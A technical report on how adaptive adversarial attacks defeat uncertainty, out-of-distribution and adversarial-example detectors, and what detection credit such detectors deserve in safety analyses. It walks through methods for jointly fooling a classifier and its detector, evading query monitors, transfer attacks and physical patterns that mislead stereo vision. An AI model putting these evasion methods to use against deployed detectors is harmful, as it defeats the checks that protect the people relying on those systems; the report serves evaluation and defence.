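# Adaptive attacks on uncertainty and out-of-distribution detectors, and the detection credit that remains

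## What the detectors measure and what detection credit is

A neural network that classifies images, text or sensor readings returns an answer for every input, even one that looks nothing like its training data. Engineers therefore often pair the network with a detector, which computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The system can send a flagged input to a human reviewer or fall back on a safer action, such as slowing a vehicle down. Some detectors look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the training data, for example because they show an object of an unknown class. Others use an uncertainty estimate, a number computed from the network that should be high when its prediction is likely to be wrong. A third kind looks for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make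 the network err.

Safety analysts care about detectors because an error noticed in time usually does less harm than one that goes unnoticed. Detection credit is the reduction in assessed risk that an analysis grants for this reason. For accidental bad inputs, a test on fresh data gives a fair idea of how much credit a detector deserves. But an attacker who knows about the detector can run an adaptive attack, which optimises the input against the network and its detector together. Results on accidental inputs are a poor guide to how the detector will perform against such an attack.

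### From logits to a flag

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, the logits, written f₁(x) to f_K(x) for an input x. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The network predicts the class with the largest pᵢ, but that value can greatly overstate the chance that the prediction is right. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, the softmax values are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, but the first doesn't necessarily mean that the prediction has a 94% chance of being right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) write that classifiers often "fail silently". When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this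 to the exponential in the softmax formula, which magnifies small differences between logits.

The same paper found that the number was still useful for ranking inputs, because wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs tended to get a lower top probability than correct predictions on familiar ones, even when both values were high. A detector can therefore give each input x a score s(x), with higher values more suspicious, and flag x when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. It can flag an ordinary input (a false alarm) or let a bad one through (a miss), and moving τ reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Developers normally set τ on ordinary data, which is plentiful, to fix the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags. At a rate of 5%, a system that handles 10,000 ordinary inputs a day produces 500 false alarms for someone to deal with, so developers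 can't simply lower τ until the misses disappear.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad inputs caught against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random bad input gets a more suspicious score than a random good one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A value below 50% means the detector usually ranks bad inputs as safer than good ones.

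AUROC is convenient, but a deployed detector has one threshold, and a respectable AUROC can go with a lot of misses at that threshold. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and showed it six collections of unfamiliar images. With the top softmax probability as the score, the average AUROC was 90.9%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed 51% of the unfamiliar images. (The literature usually labels this second figure FPR95. It counts familiar inputs as the "positives", so a "false positive" there is a miss in the sense used here.)

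### Uncertainty estimates

The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the top softmax probability. A close relative, predictive entropy, uses all the classes:

H(x) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log pᵢ(x)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has the same share. For the three logits above, it is about 0.27, against a maximum of 1.10. Both scores come from a single run of one network, so both are misleading when the network is overconfident. If it puts nearly all the probability for a noise image on one digit, the entropy is low too.

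Two popular methods try to get round this by asking whether several versions of the network agree. A deep ensemble consists of M networks, typically five, with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Its output is the average of the members' softmax outputs:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ p⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

When the members favour different classes, the average spreads over those classes and its entropy rises. Monte Carlo dropout takes less compute because it gets varied outputs from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen internal values of a network to zero. Monte Carlo dropout keeps this on at prediction time, runs the same input many times, and averages the outputs as an ensemble does.

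The versions of the model are meant to agree where the training data constrained them and disagree elsewhere. They often do, but nothing forces them to disagree on any particular unfamiliar input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives an example that involves no attacker. A network with Monte Carlo dropout was trained on handwritten digits and then tested on pictures of clothing. Entropy was higher for clothing overall, but some of the clothing pictures got very low entropy.

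### Out-of-distribution detectors

OOD detectors try to measure directly how far an input lies from the training data. Liu and colleagues proposed to do it with the logits, before softmax has thrown part of their information away. Their energy score, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

and the detector flags inputs with high energy. To see what softmax discards, subtract 4 from each logit in the earlier example, giving 1, −2 and −3. The softmax probabilities do not change at all, since only differences between logits affect them. The energy goes from about −5.07 to −1.07. Training tends to push the energy of familiar inputs down, so the overall size of the logits carries a signal. In one pair of images from the paper, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number got top softmax probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, practically the same, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.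 Across the six collections, energy cut the misses from 51% to 33% at the same 5% false alarm rate. The AUROC hardly moved, from 90.9% to 91.9%.

Other detectors work one layer earlier, with the vector of internal values from which the network computes its logits. Call this feature vector z(x). The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class k in the training data, and one covariance matrix C for the spread around those means. Its score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread:

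s(x) = minₖ (z(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z(x) − μₖ)

Scaling by C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The method implicitly models each class as a single bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. Nearest-neighbour detectors don't make this assumption. They measure the distance from z(x) to the k-th closest feature vector in the training set, which requires storing the training set's feature vectors.

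*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 detectors that engineers can add to a finished network without retraining it, and sorts them by whether they use the features, the logits or the probabilities. On data that has not been attacked, the choice between these families often makes only a modest difference. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects published AUROCs, including two comparisons with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. An ensemble reached 93.3% against 90.6% for plain softmax in one, and a Mahalanobis detector reached 93.9% against 89.9% in the other. More important for an attacker, the score in every family is a function of values inside the network, so a change to the input that moves those values can also move the score.

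### Adversarial examples and detectors trained on them

An adversarial example starts from an ordinary input x. The attacker looks for a nearby x′ that the network gets wrong, subject to a limit on the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and the double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest are unchanged. A value of ε is only meaningful alongside its norm. For CIFAR-10 a common choice is 8/255 in L∞, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that the limit is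 meant to preserve the image's meaning, so that the right answer for x is also right for x′.

Adversarial inputs are hard for the detectors described so far to catch. An adversarial picture of a dog still shows a familiar object, and the attack may well have pushed the softmax output to near certainty for "cat". A more direct approach is to train a detector on the attacks themselves. The developer runs one or more attacks on the network and trains a second classifier to tell the altered inputs from the originals. The detector's score is d(x), its estimated probability that x is adversarial. In effect, the detector learns the traces that those particular attacks leave, so its training doesn't cover an attack that leaves different traces or one that also aims for a low d(x).

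### Failure mode and effects analysis

Detection credit usually appears in a failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. The American Society for Quality's reference page *FMEA* traces the method to the US military in the 1940s and describes it as a step-by-step way to identify and prioritise possible failures. A team lists the ways in which each part or process step could fail and rates each one for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how likely someone is to notice before harm is done). In the classic version, each rating runs from 1 to 10 and the team multiplies the three. A failure nobody would notice gets the highest detection rating, which raises the product. Learned components rate badly on detection. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which discusses the car industry's functional safety standard, explains that faults in such a component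 lead to one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input, and a wrong label arrives in the same format as a right one, with no error message. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) worked through an illustrative FMEA for hospital imaging and gave the errors of a non-robust model the worst possible detection rating. They then argued that the rating could be lowered in a second pass because physicians review the output before anyone treats the patient, and this reduction is the detection credit. An automatic detector justifies the same reduction only if it would in fact flag the errors in question.

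### Average and worst case

Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of inputs and its detector misses 10% of those errors. Multiplying the two rates gives a silent failure on 0.2% of inputs. This is a reasonable estimate for accidental failures if the test inputs resemble those the classifier will receive in use. Both percentages are averages over a distribution of inputs that nobody chose with the detector in mind.

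An attacker does choose with the detector in mind. Take a collection of OOD inputs, and let M(ε) be the share of them for which some altered version x′ within the budget ε passes unflagged:

M(ε) = average over x of [ 1 if some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε has s(x′) < τ, and 0 otherwise ]

With ε = 0 this is the ordinary miss rate. It cannot fall as ε grows, because the unaltered input is always an option, and the ordinary miss rate doesn't limit how far it can rise. Suppose a detector misses 5% of unfamiliar images, and for each of the others, one allowed change in a billion would bring the score under the threshold. A test with random changes would still give a miss rate of about 5%, but an attacker able to find the rare changes would get 100%. High-dimensional inputs such as images leave a lot of room for such changes, and anyone who has the network can search for them by computing which way to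 nudge each pixel.

For a familiar input, the attacker needs both a wrong prediction and a low score. The multiplication in the first example is invalid here because it relies on the 10% miss rate applying to whatever errors occur. A successful adaptive attack selects only errors that the detector misses, so the miss rate among them is 100%, however well the detector performed on accidental errors.

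Real attacks fall somewhat short of the true worst case because they have a budget, limited computing time and varying knowledge of the target. A failed search also does not prove that no evading input exists. Even so, detectors can perform much worse under attack than they do on average. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a range of OOD detectors on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, altering both familiar and unfamiliar images. Almost all the earlier methods, including some designed to resist attack, scored below 50% AUROC, which is worse than chance.

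Whether the average or the near-worst case is the right figure depends on what the safety claim covers. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a stated operating envelope, the conditions under which it is supposed to hold, and that this envelope includes expected adversarial conditions. Mercolli and colleagues recommend adversarial examples as a stress test even where an attack is unlikely. Published scores seldom help in assessing performance under attack. Lorenz and colleagues point out that OpenOOD, the standard benchmark suite for these detectors, tests natural shifts and image corruptions but not adversarial examples. The figures an analyst is most likely to find are therefore estimates of M(0).

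## Specifying the attacker and the quantity to measure

To estimate a miss rate under attack, M(ε) for some ε above zero, an assessor first needs to describe the attacker. The same detector can look nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on what attackers want, what they know, how they can reach the system and how much they may change the input. Writing these choices down before reading any test results helps the assessor avoid settling for whichever attacker the published tests used.

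### Four goals

| Goal | Starting input | The attack succeeds when | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged error | Familiar, correctly classified | The label is wrong and s(x′) < τ | It acts on a wrong answer |
| False acceptance | OOD | s(x′) < τ | It treats an unknown object as a known one |
| False flag | Ordinary, unflagged | s(x′) ≥ τ | It falls back for no reason |
| False confidence | Any, including one the network already gets wrong | The label stays the same and the uncertainty estimate falls | It puts too much trust in the answer |

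Safety analyses mostly focus on unflagged errors, but false flags also matter when the fallback is risky. An attacker who can trigger the flag can make a car brake hard in traffic, or raise so many alarms that operators stop taking them seriously. Adjusting the threshold to reduce unflagged errors increases false flags, and vice versa, so a detector needs a separate test for each plausible attacker goal. Some attacks change only the model's confidence and not its label, so a test that measures only accuracy will miss them.

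### Knowledge, access and budget

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. An oblivious attacker targets the network without knowing about the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or the exact training data. A full-knowledge attacker also knows the parameters. This ordering makes some tests unnecessary. If oblivious attacks succeed, better-informed attackers will succeed too. If a competent full-knowledge attack fails, a limited-knowledge one should also fail.

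Access determines what an attacker can alter and learn. Someone who uploads a file or an image controls every byte of it. Someone facing a camera can only put an object, a sticker or projected light in the scene, and must account for distance, viewing angle and lighting. An attacker with query access can send inputs and learn from the outputs. If the system returns class probabilities, the attacker can use them to estimate how to adjust the input. If it returns only a label, attacks still work, but Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that these attacks often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries.

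The perturbation budget must match the attacker's access to the input. For an attacker who edits the digital image, the budget consists of a norm and a maximum size ε, and results for one norm rarely carry over to another. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each value by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a change with an L∞ size of 0.05 but an L2 size of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19. A test with L2 changes of size 1 therefore gives almost no information about L∞ changes of 0.05. For an attacker who places a printed pattern in the scene, the natural limits are the pattern's area and position, since the attacker can print anything within that area.

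With malware, there may be no meaningful limit on how many bytes an attacker can change. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that nobody judges a file by looking at its bytes, so a program with 1,000 altered bytes is still malware if it still does its damage. They still count the changed bytes to measure how difficult the attack is.

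### How little secrecy protects

Keeping the detector's parameters private does not reliably rule out the full-knowledge attacker, because attacks can transfer: an input that fools one model often fools another model trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore build a substitute, attack it with full knowledge, and submit the resulting inputs to the real system.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on a network that its developers had retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples. They split the training data in half and trained one copy of the defended network on each half. The attacker had complete access to the first copy and none to the second. Of the adversarial examples made on the first copy, 98% also fooled the second, with an average L2 distortion of 5.3. The same procedure on undefended networks also gave 98%, at a distortion of 5.1, so the detector increased the distortion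 the attacker needed by 4%.

Monte Carlo dropout did somewhat better. On handwritten digits, attacks transferred between two dropout detectors 90% of the time, and the rate rose to 98% when Carlini and Wagner allowed 15% more distortion. Against a detector that uses the network's inner layers, the rate rose from 84% to 98% with 28% more distortion. In that test the attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not the detector's. The extra distortion pushes the input further past the point where the substitute fails, which leaves a margin for differences between the two models. For dropout on CIFAR-10, transferable examples needed about four times the distortion of non-transferable ones, but the changes were still too small to see.

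These attackers had a good substitute, trained with the right recipe on data of the same kind and quality as the defender's. A real attacker may have less to work with. But Carlini and Wagner's attack on a detector that compares an input's features with those of the training images worked just as well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data.

A real attacker may also know more than the defender expects. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attachment and route it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the production version was the same as the public open-source one, and confirmed it by sending a few samples through Gmail, which gave them full knowledge of the model. They evaded Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malware file, although the model reads up to 1,536 bytes. They then worked with Google engineers on a defence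 that relies on a small set of secrets kept by the defender, much as encryption relies on a secret key. Against the hardened model, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

A secret designed into the defence can make an attack considerably harder, but merely leaving the parameters unpublished gives much weaker protection. An assessor should assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence unless the developer can say exactly what is secret, how it stays secret and how much protection it adds in a test where the attacker has a good substitute for it.

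### Detectors that monitor queries

An attacker without a good substitute model can instead query the target with many slightly different versions of an input, keeping the changes that help. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes catching such attacks by storing queries and looking for runs of similar ones. A later system, Blacklight, hashes pieces of each query and flags a query that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. It keeps a single store for all users because attackers could otherwise evade detection by spreading their queries over several accounts.

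*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) broke the early systems with an adaptive attack called OARS, which tunes the direction and size of the changes between queries so that the queries are not similar enough to cross the detection threshold. A stricter threshold catches more of these queries but also flags more benign ones. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), or QPA, tried to avoid this trade-off by linking similar queries in a graph and judging the graph as a whole. The QPA, GWAD and AdvQDet papers each claimed that their system held OARS to a success rate of zero.

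Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, got past all three defences. The standard Square Attack, which alters random square blocks of the image, was enough against GWAD. At an L∞ budget of 0.05, it succeeded on more than 99% of images, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. Against QPA, the same attack succeeded 1% of the time with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1, but 32.5% with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The L∞ budget allows much more change, which makes the gap less surprising.

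AdvQDet was harder to beat. It uses an image encoder trained to recognise altered versions of the same picture to compare queries, and it caught OARS within three queries. Ali and colleagues pasted the centre of the target image into a different, unrelated photograph for each query. They optimised only this central patch and continued after the first wrong answer to build up a margin. They then restored the original border so that the final image stayed within the budget. This fooled the system on 21% of images in a single run at ε = 0.05, and on 39% after nine restarts from new random starting points. With 21 restarts and ε raised in steps to 0.09, it fooled the system on 75.5%. Restarts are a realistic tactic because a store of past queries cannot grow forever. QPA, for example, clears its store every 24 hours.

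AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of the queries in a plain Square Attack with many squares, all but about two of the 700 in each run. The attack still succeeded on 49% of images after the same 21 restarts and increases in ε, so the share of queries flagged is a poor guide to the share of attacks stopped. AdvQDet also raised many false alarms on German traffic signs, which look alike, flagging 99.5% of the 80 km/h signs at one threshold and 73% under a stricter definition of similarity. Adding random cropping to the system cut the success rate of the strongest patch attack from 75.5% to 49%.

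The detector of Lee and colleagues uses a second kind of evidence, a pattern over time in the class probabilities. This pattern appears in an attack because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Frames from a surveillance camera are as similar to each other as attack queries are, but their probabilities should lack the pattern. The system also keeps the randomness in its fingerprints secret, to guard against an evasion that the team had carried out on Blacklight. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, and resisted OARS.

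Even a perfect query monitor would do little against a transfer attack, because the attacker searches on their own computer and the target may receive only the finished input. The monitor can earn credit against attackers who depend on queries, but analysts who grant that credit need a reason to believe that no usable substitute model is available.

### Patterns in the scene

Some physical attacks require neither a substitute nor queries, because many systems share the same weakness. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes one in stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance is then

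Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. A shift of 40 pixels would put the object at 7.5 metres, and one of 20 pixels at 15 metres.

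Sara Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of that vehicle. The error was large enough to trigger an unnecessary safety response such as braking. The team found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place was enough to exploit it. Fences and other objects with regular patterns can cause the same error by accident, so analysts should consider it even if they assume no attacker.

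The experiments tested depth estimates rather than a detector, but a detector that uses the same two images would receive the same misleading stripes. A physical test is needed to find out whether it would flag them, because digital tests are an unreliable substitute. In *DepthVanish* (2025), repeated textures misled stereo systems when researchers inserted them into image files but did poorly as real patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures made the real patches work, even against a commercial depth camera. A defender who had tested only patches without gaps could easily have concluded that the physical threat was small.

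### Whether real attackers go to this trouble

Most strong attacks in the research literature use gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each input value affects the network's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers rely on simple tactics instead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved gradients. They also examined data on some 9,000 web pages that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a sample of the rest contained decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-place teams used only their expertise in the field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based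 Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for network intrusion detection, where outsiders normally can neither see the model's gradients nor query it.

This evidence is a good reason to test simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones, but a weaker reason to leave the sophisticated ones out. The phishing sample consisted of pages that went to human experts because the detector was unsure about them. A successful adaptive attack would produce a page that the detector accepts with confidence, so the page would not be in the sample. Incident reports have a similar gap, because someone has to notice a failure and work out its cause before reporting it. The team's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

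Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks have been rare in practice, and mention the usual explanation that they are seldom the easiest route. In Gmail's case, however, changing a few bytes to mislead the router was easier than disguising the malware from a specialised scanner. The expertise needed may also be becoming easier to obtain. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can break published defences without human help, and describes the task as hard but not intractable. AI systems have become much better at programming since its publication.

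People outside research laboratories also have a motive. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) reports on a decal by the musician and engineer Benn Jordan. Its small dots often stop automatic readers from recording a licence plate that people can read easily.

The objection mainly affects the estimate of how likely an attack is, which security standards rate separately as attack feasibility. An attack's rarity doesn't improve the detector's chance of noticing it. But Apruzzese and colleagues are right that a defence against limited-knowledge attackers has some value, since such attackers are more common. An analysis can include that value if it specifies which attackers the value applies to.

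### The joint evasion rate

For unflagged errors, the quantity to measure is the joint evasion rate: the share of attacked inputs that the network misclassifies and the detector fails to flag, at a fixed false alarm rate. Let α be that false alarm rate and τ_α the threshold that produces it on ordinary data. For an input x with correct label y, let x′ be the altered version that the attack finds within the budget ε. Then

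J(ε, α) = average over x of [ 1 if the label of x′ differs from y and s(x′) < τ_α, and 0 otherwise ]

The tester has to fix the threshold before the attack and check both conditions on the same altered input, because separate totals don't determine the joint evasion rate. If the network misclassifies 900 of 1,000 attacked images and the detector flags 600, the joint rate could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the tester runs several attacks, an input should count as evaded when any of them succeeds, since a real attacker can try more than one. OOD inputs have no correct label to preserve, so for them the tester measures M(ε). For false flags, the tester measures the share of ordinary inputs that the attacker can push over the threshold.

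An AUROC cannot replace this figure, because an attacker can aim just below the one threshold in use. Suppose an attack stops as soon as the score is safely below the threshold, leaving every attacked input more suspicious than 94% of ordinary inputs. The AUROC is then 94%, but at a false alarm rate of 5% the detector flags only inputs more suspicious than 95% of ordinary ones, so it misses every attack. AUROC also does not measure how many attacked inputs led the classifier to a wrong answer.

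Accuracy, the share of inputs that the detector sorts correctly into good and bad, does not distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. On a test set that is half ordinary and half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has an accuracy of 60%. A detector that catches 90% of attacks but flags 70% of ordinary inputs has the same accuracy, though it would be unusable in most systems. If only one input in 10,000 is hostile, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The assessor should use a lower rate if 1% would give the operators more false alarms than they can handle.

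## Building an attack on the model and its detector together

If the tester's search misses any evading input, the measured joint evasion rate is too low and the detector looks better than it is. For a familiar input, the search has to find a change within the budget that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. Researchers usually start from a standard attack on the classifier alone and change its objective.

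### The attack on the classifier alone

Most attacks build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a loss function, a number that grows as the network does worse on the input. A common choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y(x), which rises as the correct class loses probability. The attacker then follows the gradient of this loss, written ∇L. For an L∞ budget, one step of the attack is

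xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Every pixel moves by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss, and Proj then clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel can reach this limit in four steps, and the search then continues along the limit. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving a detector from one network to another, uses 20 steps of this size in one of its attacks and 100 iterations in another. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points within the limit, because a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

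The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that works instead of fixing a budget in advance. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ fᵢ(x′) − fₜ(x′), −κ )

Here t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The difference inside ℓ is the largest other logit minus the target's logit. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and the second class as the target, ℓ is 3. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal and stops falling once the target's logit is larger by κ, so κ sets how confident the wrong answer will be. A binary search finds a good value for c. The same ℓ works inside PGD with a fixed budget. From here on, ℓ stands for a loss of this kind that the attacker tries to minimize.

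Using logits instead of probabilities keeps the gradient at a manageable size. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain that the cross-entropy gradient can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are nearly level, and 0.00001 or smaller when the network is confident. This difference normally doesn't matter in PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. However, one of the 13 defences they re-examined came with a custom PGD that left the sign out. At a budget of 0.1, it succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the logit loss, a gap that they traced to the missing sign. Taking the sign no longer solves the problem when the attacker adds a detector term to the loss, because PGD adds the two gradients together first.

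### Adding the detector

The obvious way to bring in the detector is a weighted penalty:

minimise ℓ(x′) + λ · s(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The weight λ sets how much the attack prioritizes evading the detector relative to fooling the classifier. If λ is too small, the detector flags the misclassified inputs, and if it is too large, the inputs look normal to the detector but the network still classifies them correctly. No value is natural, because the two terms can have different units, as with a logit difference and a Mahalanobis distance. The tests of OOD detectors described later in this report give an idea of how much the choice can matter.

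*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that compares the outputs of two vision models, one that locates objects and one that labels the regions of the image. An attack on both models together severely reduced their accuracy, but their outputs had a consistency score of only 0.34. Adding a weighted consistency term to the attack's loss raised the score to 0.52. Both models still scored below 3% on the standard precision measure, so the attack remained almost as damaging. The term is weighted because the larger loss may otherwise dominate the gradients.

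A simple refinement is to replace s(x′) with max(s(x′) − τ, 0), so that the attacker gains nothing by lowering a detector score that is already low enough. Carlini and Wagner used a similar penalty against a detector that estimates the density of training data around an input's feature vector. Their penalty fell to zero once the altered image looked more typical than half the training images. They also split the search into two phases so that each could use a different constant. The first phase fooled only the classifier, and the second started from that result and changed it until it no longer set off the detector.

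Their other construction avoids the separate penalty by turning the classifier and detector into one classifier with an extra "flagged" class. Let D(x) be the detector's own logit, positive when it flags the input. The combined function G keeps the K class logits and adds one more:

Gᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) for i = 1, …, K
G_K₊₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ fⱼ(x)

With the logits 5, 2 and 1 again, D = 0.4 makes the extra logit 1.4 × 5 = 7. This exceeds all three, so G outputs "flagged". If D = −0.4, the extra logit is 3, and G outputs the classifier's usual class. The formula relies on the largest logit being positive. The attacker runs an ordinary targeted attack on G. If G outputs the wrong class t, the classifier has mislabeled the input and the detector has not flagged it. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula so that G would be mostly linear, with values on the same scale as the logits. When the detector's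 score comes from probabilities instead, the scales differ again, which is why their first attempt to defeat a dropout detector failed.

A further option is to copy an input that the detector already accepts. The attacker picks an ordinary image x* from another class and minimises

‖f(x′) − f(x*)‖²

so that the network's logits for the altered image match those for x*. Softmax confidence, entropy and the energy score depend only on the logits, so an exact match would give exactly the score of x*, whatever formula the detector uses. Matching feature vectors instead would do the same to a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector. Tramèr and colleagues tried logit matching on a detector that checks whether logits stay stable when noise is added to the image. Standard PGD had failed because it makes the network abnormally confident, and attacks that seek the smallest change had failed because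 they stop so close to the class boundary that noise undoes them. Logit matching avoids both extremes. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. The team expects the trick to work less well on classifiers trained to resist attack, whose logits are harder to match.

The objective is simpler for the other attacker goals: the attacker minimises s(x′) to get an OOD input accepted and maximises it to cause a false flag. Even so, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that some earlier papers had tested OOD detectors by attacking only the classifier, never the detector's own score.

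### An example in two dimensions

A small example shows the whole search. Suppose inputs are points (u, v) in a plane. Class A has mean (−3, 0) and class B has mean (3, 0). Both have identity covariance, so each forms a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The two classes are equally common, so the best classifier picks the nearer mean, and its boundary is the vertical line u = 0.

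The detector is a Mahalanobis detector. With identity covariance, its score is just the squared distance to the nearest mean. For a round two-dimensional cloud, the chance that a point lies more than r from its own mean is exp(−r²/2). Setting this to 5% gives

r = √(−2 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.448

so the detector flags any point more than 2.448 from both means, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The accepted region consists of two discs, one around each mean.

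An oblivious attacker starts at (−3, 0), the most typical point of class A, and looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong label. The nearest point on the boundary is (0, 0), at a distance of 3.0, and the classifier labels points just past it as B. Such a point is still almost 3 from the mean of B, beyond the detector's threshold of 2.448, so the detector flags it. A test that used only this attack would therefore report perfect detection.

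An adaptive attacker needs a point inside the disc around (3, 0). The whole disc lies to the right of the boundary, so every point in it has the wrong label. The closest one to the start lies on the straight line between the means:

(3 − 2.448, 0) = (0.552, 0)

This point is 3.552 from the start, and a point just inside the disc passes the detector. The attacker therefore has to move just over 3.55 instead of 3.0, or about 18% farther. An attacker who can move that far always gets the wrong label without being flagged.

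An oblivious attacker with a larger budget can get past this detector by accident, even though the detector catches the oblivious attack that makes a smaller change. With a budget of 4, PGD keeps increasing the model's confidence and ends at (1, 0), only 2 away from the mean of B, where the detector accepts the input.

### Conflicting gradients

The same example shows how a weighted penalty can go wrong. The logit for B minus the logit for A is 6u, so a loss that keeps rewarding confidence is ℓ = −6u. To the left of the boundary, the attacker minimises

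−6u + λ(u + 3)²

The first term pulls the point to the right, toward class B. The second pulls it back to the left, because the starting point is the least suspicious in the class. The two pulls cancel at u = −3 + 3/λ. With λ = 2, the search stalls at (−1.5, 0), where the detector accepts the point and the classifier labels it correctly. With λ = 0.5 and a budget of 4, the point crosses the boundary and ends at (1, 0), where it fools both the classifier and the detector. A tester who tried only λ = 2 would wrongly conclude that the detector had stopped the attacker.

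With a large budget, no fixed λ works. The point crosses the boundary only if λ is below 1. Past the boundary, the two pulls balance 3/λ beyond the mean of B, and the detector accepts that point only if 3/λ is less than 2.448, so λ must be above 1.22. Capping the classification loss, as κ does in the Carlini–Wagner loss, solves this. Once the point is misclassified by the chosen margin, the rightward pull disappears and the detector term draws the point into the disc.

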